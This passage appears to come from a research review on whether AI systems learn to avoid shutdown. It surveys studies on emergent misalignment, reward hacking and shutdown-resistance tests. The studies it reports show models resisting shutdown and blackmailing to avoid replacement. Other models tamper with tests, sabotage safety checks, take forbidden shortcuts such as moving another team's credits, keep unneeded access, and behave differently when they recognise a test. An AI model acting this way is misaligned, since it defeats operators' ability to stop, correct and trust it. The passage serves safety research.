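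It is also unclear which part of the pretraining text matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in their AI-related content. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports recommendations, all four became misaligned, even those that had behaved much better beforehand. So a model apparently doesn't need to have read a particular kind of text about AI to become misaligned in this way, and learning from human characters in ordinary text may be enough. The same may not hold for a concept of being switched off, since text about AI is an obvious place to learn it and none of the three datasets involves shutdown.

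### When the broad habit does not appear

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences in eight categories, including power-seeking and self-preservation, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. They also compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

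| Model | Parameters | Difference, first run | Difference, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models were significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both runs, and the seven models missing from the table showed no effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent emergent misalignment requires more than 200 billion parameters. That may be true of insecure code, but other training data can cause misalignment in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Edward Turner and others in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

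Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. Across the runs that ended in misalignment, stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the skill. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't access, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

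Betley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about early stopping. They followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and measured both its answers and the probabilities it assigned to misaligned choices. From around step 40, those probabilities climbed steadily while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code, so there was no clean stopping point.

The models and datasets were similar, so the difference in measurement may explain much of this. A comparison based on 720 completions can miss a small shift in the probabilities. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests. Stopping early may therefore leave a weak general tendency in place.

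The effect can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but traces it largely to a difference in reply length. With reply lengths equalized, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. The researchers consider the phenomenon much more brittle than earlier work implied, because minor properties of the training data could change the outcome.

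Fine-tuning on facts often generalises too little. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland, 2025) reports that, overall, models drew more flexible inferences from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generalised better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context. A student of the planner might learn that one red button halts robots without inferring that other devices do, unless the training data included those cases. Even in large pretrained models, then, fine-tuning on narrow data does not normally produce broad generalisation, so emergent misalignment needs a special explanation, such as a character already present in the model.

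### From cheating on tests to removing oversight

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, resembles the planner's situation more than bad advice does. The model learns one way to get more reward, and the question is whether it then adopts others.

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), reinforcement learning on fairly overt ways of gaming a task led to some generalisation to subtler and more elaborate ones, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit scoring rules. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this caused emergent misalignment even though the data contained nothing harmful, but that the effect was weak or absent in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Askin and colleagues mention a study of reward hacking in production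 training, in which filtering out the episodes with hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. This is a further reason to doubt that engineers can remove a planner's shutdown avoidance just by dropping the runs that show it.

Wang and colleagues give the most detail. They used reinforcement learning to train a model from the o3-mini family to program, with a weak grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests for its code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same kinds of problem with a stricter grader almost never cheated. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of cheating.

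All these models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, so learning to cheat had not made them malicious. But when safety oversight hindered an assigned objective, for example when removing safety checks would make a system more efficient, the models that had learned to cheat sabotaged the oversight substantially more often than the controls. In the o3-mini experiment, the cheating model's sabotage rate rose during training, while the control's fell. The cheating models were also more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have.

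*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking highly generalisable. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is only partly true. The cheating spread to other ways of getting round a check, but not to praising violence or plotting to rule the world.

This is the narrow-training experiment most similar to shutdown avoidance. A safety check and a stop button both limit how well a system can do on its objective, and a general habit of removing such limits would apply to both. The models could instead have learned a narrower rule, such as "change whatever checks the work". That rule would extend from tests to safety checks, which look similar in code, but not to a technician with a radio cut-off. Wang and colleagues call their study of reward hacking preliminary, and its scenarios do not show which of the two the models learned.

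### A student that has read nothing

A network trained from scratch on a planner's moves has no concept of death or of villains it could imitate. If emergent misalignment depends on pretraining, it is weak evidence about what such a network will learn.

Askin and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt described a sequence of steps, and each task had two possible answers, such as the last step or the first. They labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was harmful. They first trained the network on all combinations of topic and task, then taught it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally trained it to give the misaligned answer in a single combination. The switch spread to other topics when the task stayed the same, but much less to other tasks, as it had in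 the language models.

So a network can generalise widely from narrow examples without any knowledge of human character. But this network had earlier experience to draw on, since its first round of training had covered every topic and task. Askin and colleagues found that the switch spread further from tasks the network had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread further when the first round contained a larger share of misaligned examples. The spread seems to depend on whether earlier training has connected the situations, and human text is only one source of such connections.

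A planner's records could also teach broad habits if they covered many kinds of hazard. Leela, a chess network trained on no human text, learned its protective habit from varied positions. But if a student were trained from scratch on examples of only one stop button, nothing in its training would link that button to a radio cut-off.

A student that starts as a pretrained language model might make that link after seeing one button, but it is harder to predict what it would learn from the planner's detours. They could bring out a concept of self-preservation or one of punctuality, since the planner avoids the button only because a halted robot delivers nothing. The insecure-code experiment suggests that the wording around the moves could affect which one the student learns. If engineers recorded the detours as text, adding "to avoid being switched off" to the list of turns might produce a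 different student than adding "to deliver on time" to the same list.

The proportions also differ from those in the fine-tuning experiments. Betley and colleagues' dataset consisted entirely of insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed in secure code, mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure, whereas in health data, 25% bad advice was enough. In the planner's records, only about one state in 12 is a junction where the robot turns away from the button, and the rest show ordinary driving. That driving would heavily dilute the evasions in a pretrained student's training unless engineers gave them extra weight in the loss, as Christoffersen and colleagues did with changes of task.

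## How trained language models behave in shutdown and power-seeking tests

Researchers have repeatedly tested commercial language models for shutdown avoidance. The results show how widely the behaviour occurs across tasks, wordings and models, but they reveal little about its origin, because developers disclose only a small part of how they train these models. A model might have learned to get round obstacles from reinforcement learning, human text or another model's outputs, and the test results could look the same in each case. The tests therefore provide evidence on whether shutdown avoidance can be general, but no direct evidence on whether a model would learn such general behaviour by copying a planner.

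### A shutdown warning during a maths quiz

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who first reported it in 2025 and published a journal version, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, in 2026. According to the summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

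OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this is one study of one task in which nobody could be harmed, and that the problem lies largely with one of the thirteen models. The second objection holds only for runs in which the models were told to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted shutdown in about 90% of runs, although nobody had told them to prioritize it over the quiz.

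Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar environment in 2025 and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in it. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. This standard is stricter than Schlatter and colleagues', because a model that saved its work first or submitted its answers early counted as non-compliant.

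| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and it should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

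The wording that produced full compliance made two changes at once, specifying which instruction took priority and explaining how to comply. Some earlier failures were apparently attempts to comply, in which Gemini stopped issuing commands altogether because it took this to be the way to accept shutdown. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, whether or not they were told about a replacement.

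Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear priorities explain most of the behaviour in this environment. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying in operation, and a thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. In their tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the ones they wrote, so small differences in wording matter a great deal.

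The runs in which the quiz was already over are better evidence against a survival drive than the runs with clarified instructions. A model that valued staying in operation for its own sake might still follow a clarified instruction, but it would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the quiz as during it.

### The dispute over what counts as instrumental convergence

In the comments on the re-examination, one critic accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a model which resists shutdown because it would stop the current task is reasoning as instrumental convergence describes. In his view, the argument never required a permanent attachment to staying on. The danger would be about the same if each new instance of a model could work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, whatever the task was. He thought the models' compliance with explicit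 instructions showed only that, for now, they gave instructions more weight than this reasoning.

A member of the DeepMind team replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model protects the task in its prompt, from a general tendency to preserve itself that it acquired in training. Narrow convergence and instruction-following alone could explain the quiz, so he no longer counted it as evidence of a general tendency. The distinction mattered to him because developers can override goals that come from the prompt by adding a constraint, but a prompt instruction might not override a goal acquired in training.

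The critic doubted that such constraints would scale, because people would have to anticipate and forbid every harmful means that a capable system might find useful. He predicted that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would not stop the shutdown avoidance unless it mentioned shutdown. The team member agreed about this case, but thought the instruction would fail because the model could not tell what the user wanted in such a strange situation. One of his colleagues compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle.

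The critic is right that the behaviour can be instrumental without a standing drive, and the team member is right that the quiz gives no evidence of such a drive. It matters a lot which account better describes a distilled student. The delivery robot gets no written instructions, so if it avoided shutdown, its owners could not correct it by clarifying the prompt. They would have to retrain it or change the building.

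### When a forbidden shortcut is useful

A clearer test varies how much an instrumental action helps while keeping the rest of the situation fixed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with seven tasks based on ordinary office and server work, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a virtual machine is retired. Every task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the controls that retire the machine. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. Automatic checks of the resulting files and settings determined the scores, except in two cases that the researchers corrected by hand.

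The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Converted from the differences that the paper reports, the counts for each condition are:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden and useful (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
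| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes made no difference, while blocking the approved procedure multiplied the shortcuts by nine. The two conditions that permitted the shortcut are the most relevant to a standing drive. If models had a general habit of acquiring resources or keeping machines running, they should sometimes have done so when it was allowed but useless. They did it once in 210 runs, compared with 17 when it was useful. (These 18 cases broke no rule. In the other six conditions, the rate was 5.4%.)

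The models' own explanations are consistent with this. In 78 of the 86 cases, they linked the shortcut to the task in ordinary prose. In 74 they had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 they had opened a document stating the limits before they crossed them. When the approved procedure could not make up a budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and noted that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

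The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. In a follow-up on those three tasks, again with the approved procedure blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A policy reminder, an explicit limit in the prompt, or an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. Modest clarifications had a similar effect in the quiz, removing much of the behaviour but not all of it.

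Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that results in the blocked condition also depend on how easily a model can get past the block in each task. In the termination tasks, a training run or a machine with unfinished work faces shutdown. Keeping it running protects the work, but it is unclear whether this also protects the model. The results are therefore stronger evidence about instrumental behaviour in general than about self-preservation.

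### Power that the task does not need

An agent with a broad instrumental habit might also gather power that its work doesn't require. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for this by having seven models administer a simulated Linux server. The tasks allowed unnecessary steps that would be useful later, such as keeping access after a job was done. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks.

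Another model judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rates ran from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.3% and 1.5%. Gemini's rate probably overstates its tendency to seek power. After finishing a task, it often began the next one in the queue without being asked, guessing the requirements from the title, and the researchers attribute some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination. The overall rate could be too low, since the researchers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared and assumed that the rest were harmless.

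In two of the conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with this threat alone and 14 of 700 with no threat. When the instructions also warned that the researchers would look for cheating, it flagged 15 of 700 both with and without the threat. The threat therefore did not increase power-seeking overall, although a modest effect could go undetected with so few flagged tasks. The threat did change how Claude Opus 4.6 worked, because when its pass rate was below the threshold, it often went back to repair failed tasks and openly cited the threshold as the reason. An operator would also want failed work repaired, so this could reflect a tendency to pursue good results as much as a tendency to avoid termination.

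These rates exclude the behaviour most similar to resisting a stop button, which the researchers scored separately as resistance to goal modification. During the runs, they sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task, along with a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, often asking for better proof. These refusals are hard to interpret because a model that believes an alert is forged may be refusing it to protect its operator.

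In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed much of this ambiguity by giving agents a tool to check whether a stop request carried the operator's signature. They inserted requests at different points in recorded programming sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

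Without the tool, the same model failed to comply 47.5% of the time on those tasks. The rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also planted false stop requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files that the agents read. Fable 5 stopped for one of the 32 requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them. Much apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about who is asking. But caution can't explain all of it, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the tool had confirmed the request.

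Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that prevented its operator from sending a request would score as fully compliant. A distilled student that had learned only its planner's early detours could therefore pass all of these tests.

### Three explanations for resistance

A model that avoids shutdown in a test might do so for several reasons:

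- A standing drive: training has given the model a tendency to stay in operation, whatever its task.
- Fresh reasoning: the model works out on the spot that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task it was given.
- A learned response: the model's training has linked certain prompts, such as an announcement that it will be replaced, with resistance, and it continues the pattern.

These explanations correspond roughly to three of the things a distilled student could learn. A standing drive is like a general instrumental heuristic, fresh reasoning is like the student's own search, and a learned response is like a local rule. As with the robot's detours, the explanations predict different behaviour only in certain situations.

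| Situation | Standing drive | Fresh reasoning | Learned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Resists if the wording is familiar |
| Shutdown that would help to complete the task | Resists | Welcomes it | Resists if the wording is familiar |
| Unfamiliar event that would halt the model mid-task | Resists | Resists | No particular response |

These predictions assume that the model understands it will be shut down and that no instruction specifies how it should respond. A clear enough instruction could make the model comply under all three explanations. Engineers could learn more by keeping the instructions fixed and separately varying whether staying on is useful and how familiar the threat looks.

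The results so far suggest that models reason afresh about each situation rather than follow a standing drive. Models complied once the quiz was over, and they almost never took a permitted shortcut that served no purpose. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, models in all three settings resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to continue. But wording also seems to matter. In the developer sessions, models resisted a plain request to stop 2.7% of the time but a human overseer's order to halt only 0.4% of the time, close to the 0.3% for cancellation. The request and the order left the task equally unfinished, so reasoning about the task alone would not predict this difference.

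*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for learned responses. The researchers showed 23 models test scores for two AI systems and asked whether the better one should replace the other. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the successor. Across 1,000 scenarios, this happened in 3.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. Most of the models exceeded 40%.

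The prompt had only just assigned the models these roles. A drive to preserve the actual model would not obviously extend to a fictional system, whereas a habit of arguing for whichever side one is assigned would produce this reversal. However, most of the inconsistency came from the role facing replacement, which is a more specific pattern than general advocacy. Longer reasoning reduced the bias. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, showed it in 69.8% of cases with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. This suggests that the bias is a quick response to the role, which further reasoning partly corrects, rather than a conclusion the model reaches by reasoning. Supervised training can create such a response. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that argued against shutdown after fine-tuning on short answers that defended their continued operation.

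The best evidence for a standing drive comes from a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which models managed a fictional company's email and learned that they were about to be replaced. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities, so neither a conflict over goals nor an unfinished task explains this behavior. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others questioned the claim that the new model shared their priorities, or argued that losing them would harm the company.

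The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may have been solving the immediate problem. It concludes that studies that use such conspicuous situations cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario. Fiction also has many stories about a threatened AI and a compromising secret, so it is plausible that the models learned the response from them.

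None of this rules out a standing drive. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt, and that a model with harmful goals from training might resist more. A commenter on the quiz suggested putting the shutdown request in conflict with a goal the model learned in fine-tuning. That would be closer to the situation of a distilled student, whose goals, if it has any, come from its training.

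### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might comply because it expects someone to check, or resist because it takes the shutdown for part of a puzzle. Both kinds of reasoning appear in the experiments. In 33% of the non-compliant runs in the DeepMind team's version of the quiz, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the challenge. The share rose to 89% when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test.

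Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more or less inclined to avoid shutdown, and researchers can't correct for this without knowing how often each effect occurs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model had recognised the test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, ten of them from runs without a shortcut. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and some of the models' reasoning was encrypted, so the researchers couldn't read it.

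Telling the model that it is being tested gives a more direct measure. Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompts for two versions of one Qwen model. The bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the version trained to reason at length and rose from 76.6% to 78.7% in the other. The fall is weak evidence for their interpretation that reasoning models adapt to being tested, because the reasoning version's rate without the sentence varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

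Realistic material makes a test somewhat harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. After the stop request, the average was 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the altered developer sessions looked no more like tests than genuine transcripts did. However, the model being tested may pick up on different cues than the two models that made these estimates.

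UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is outside tests. *Model Incrimination* argues that a bad action does not prove a bad motive, since confusion can produce the same action, and proposes that investigators list the possible causes and test them against each other. For the language models above, the list has to include the model's belief that nothing real is at stake. A robot trained from scratch on a planner's moves would have no concept of a test, so an engineer could leave out that explanation if the robot avoided an unfamiliar cut-off.
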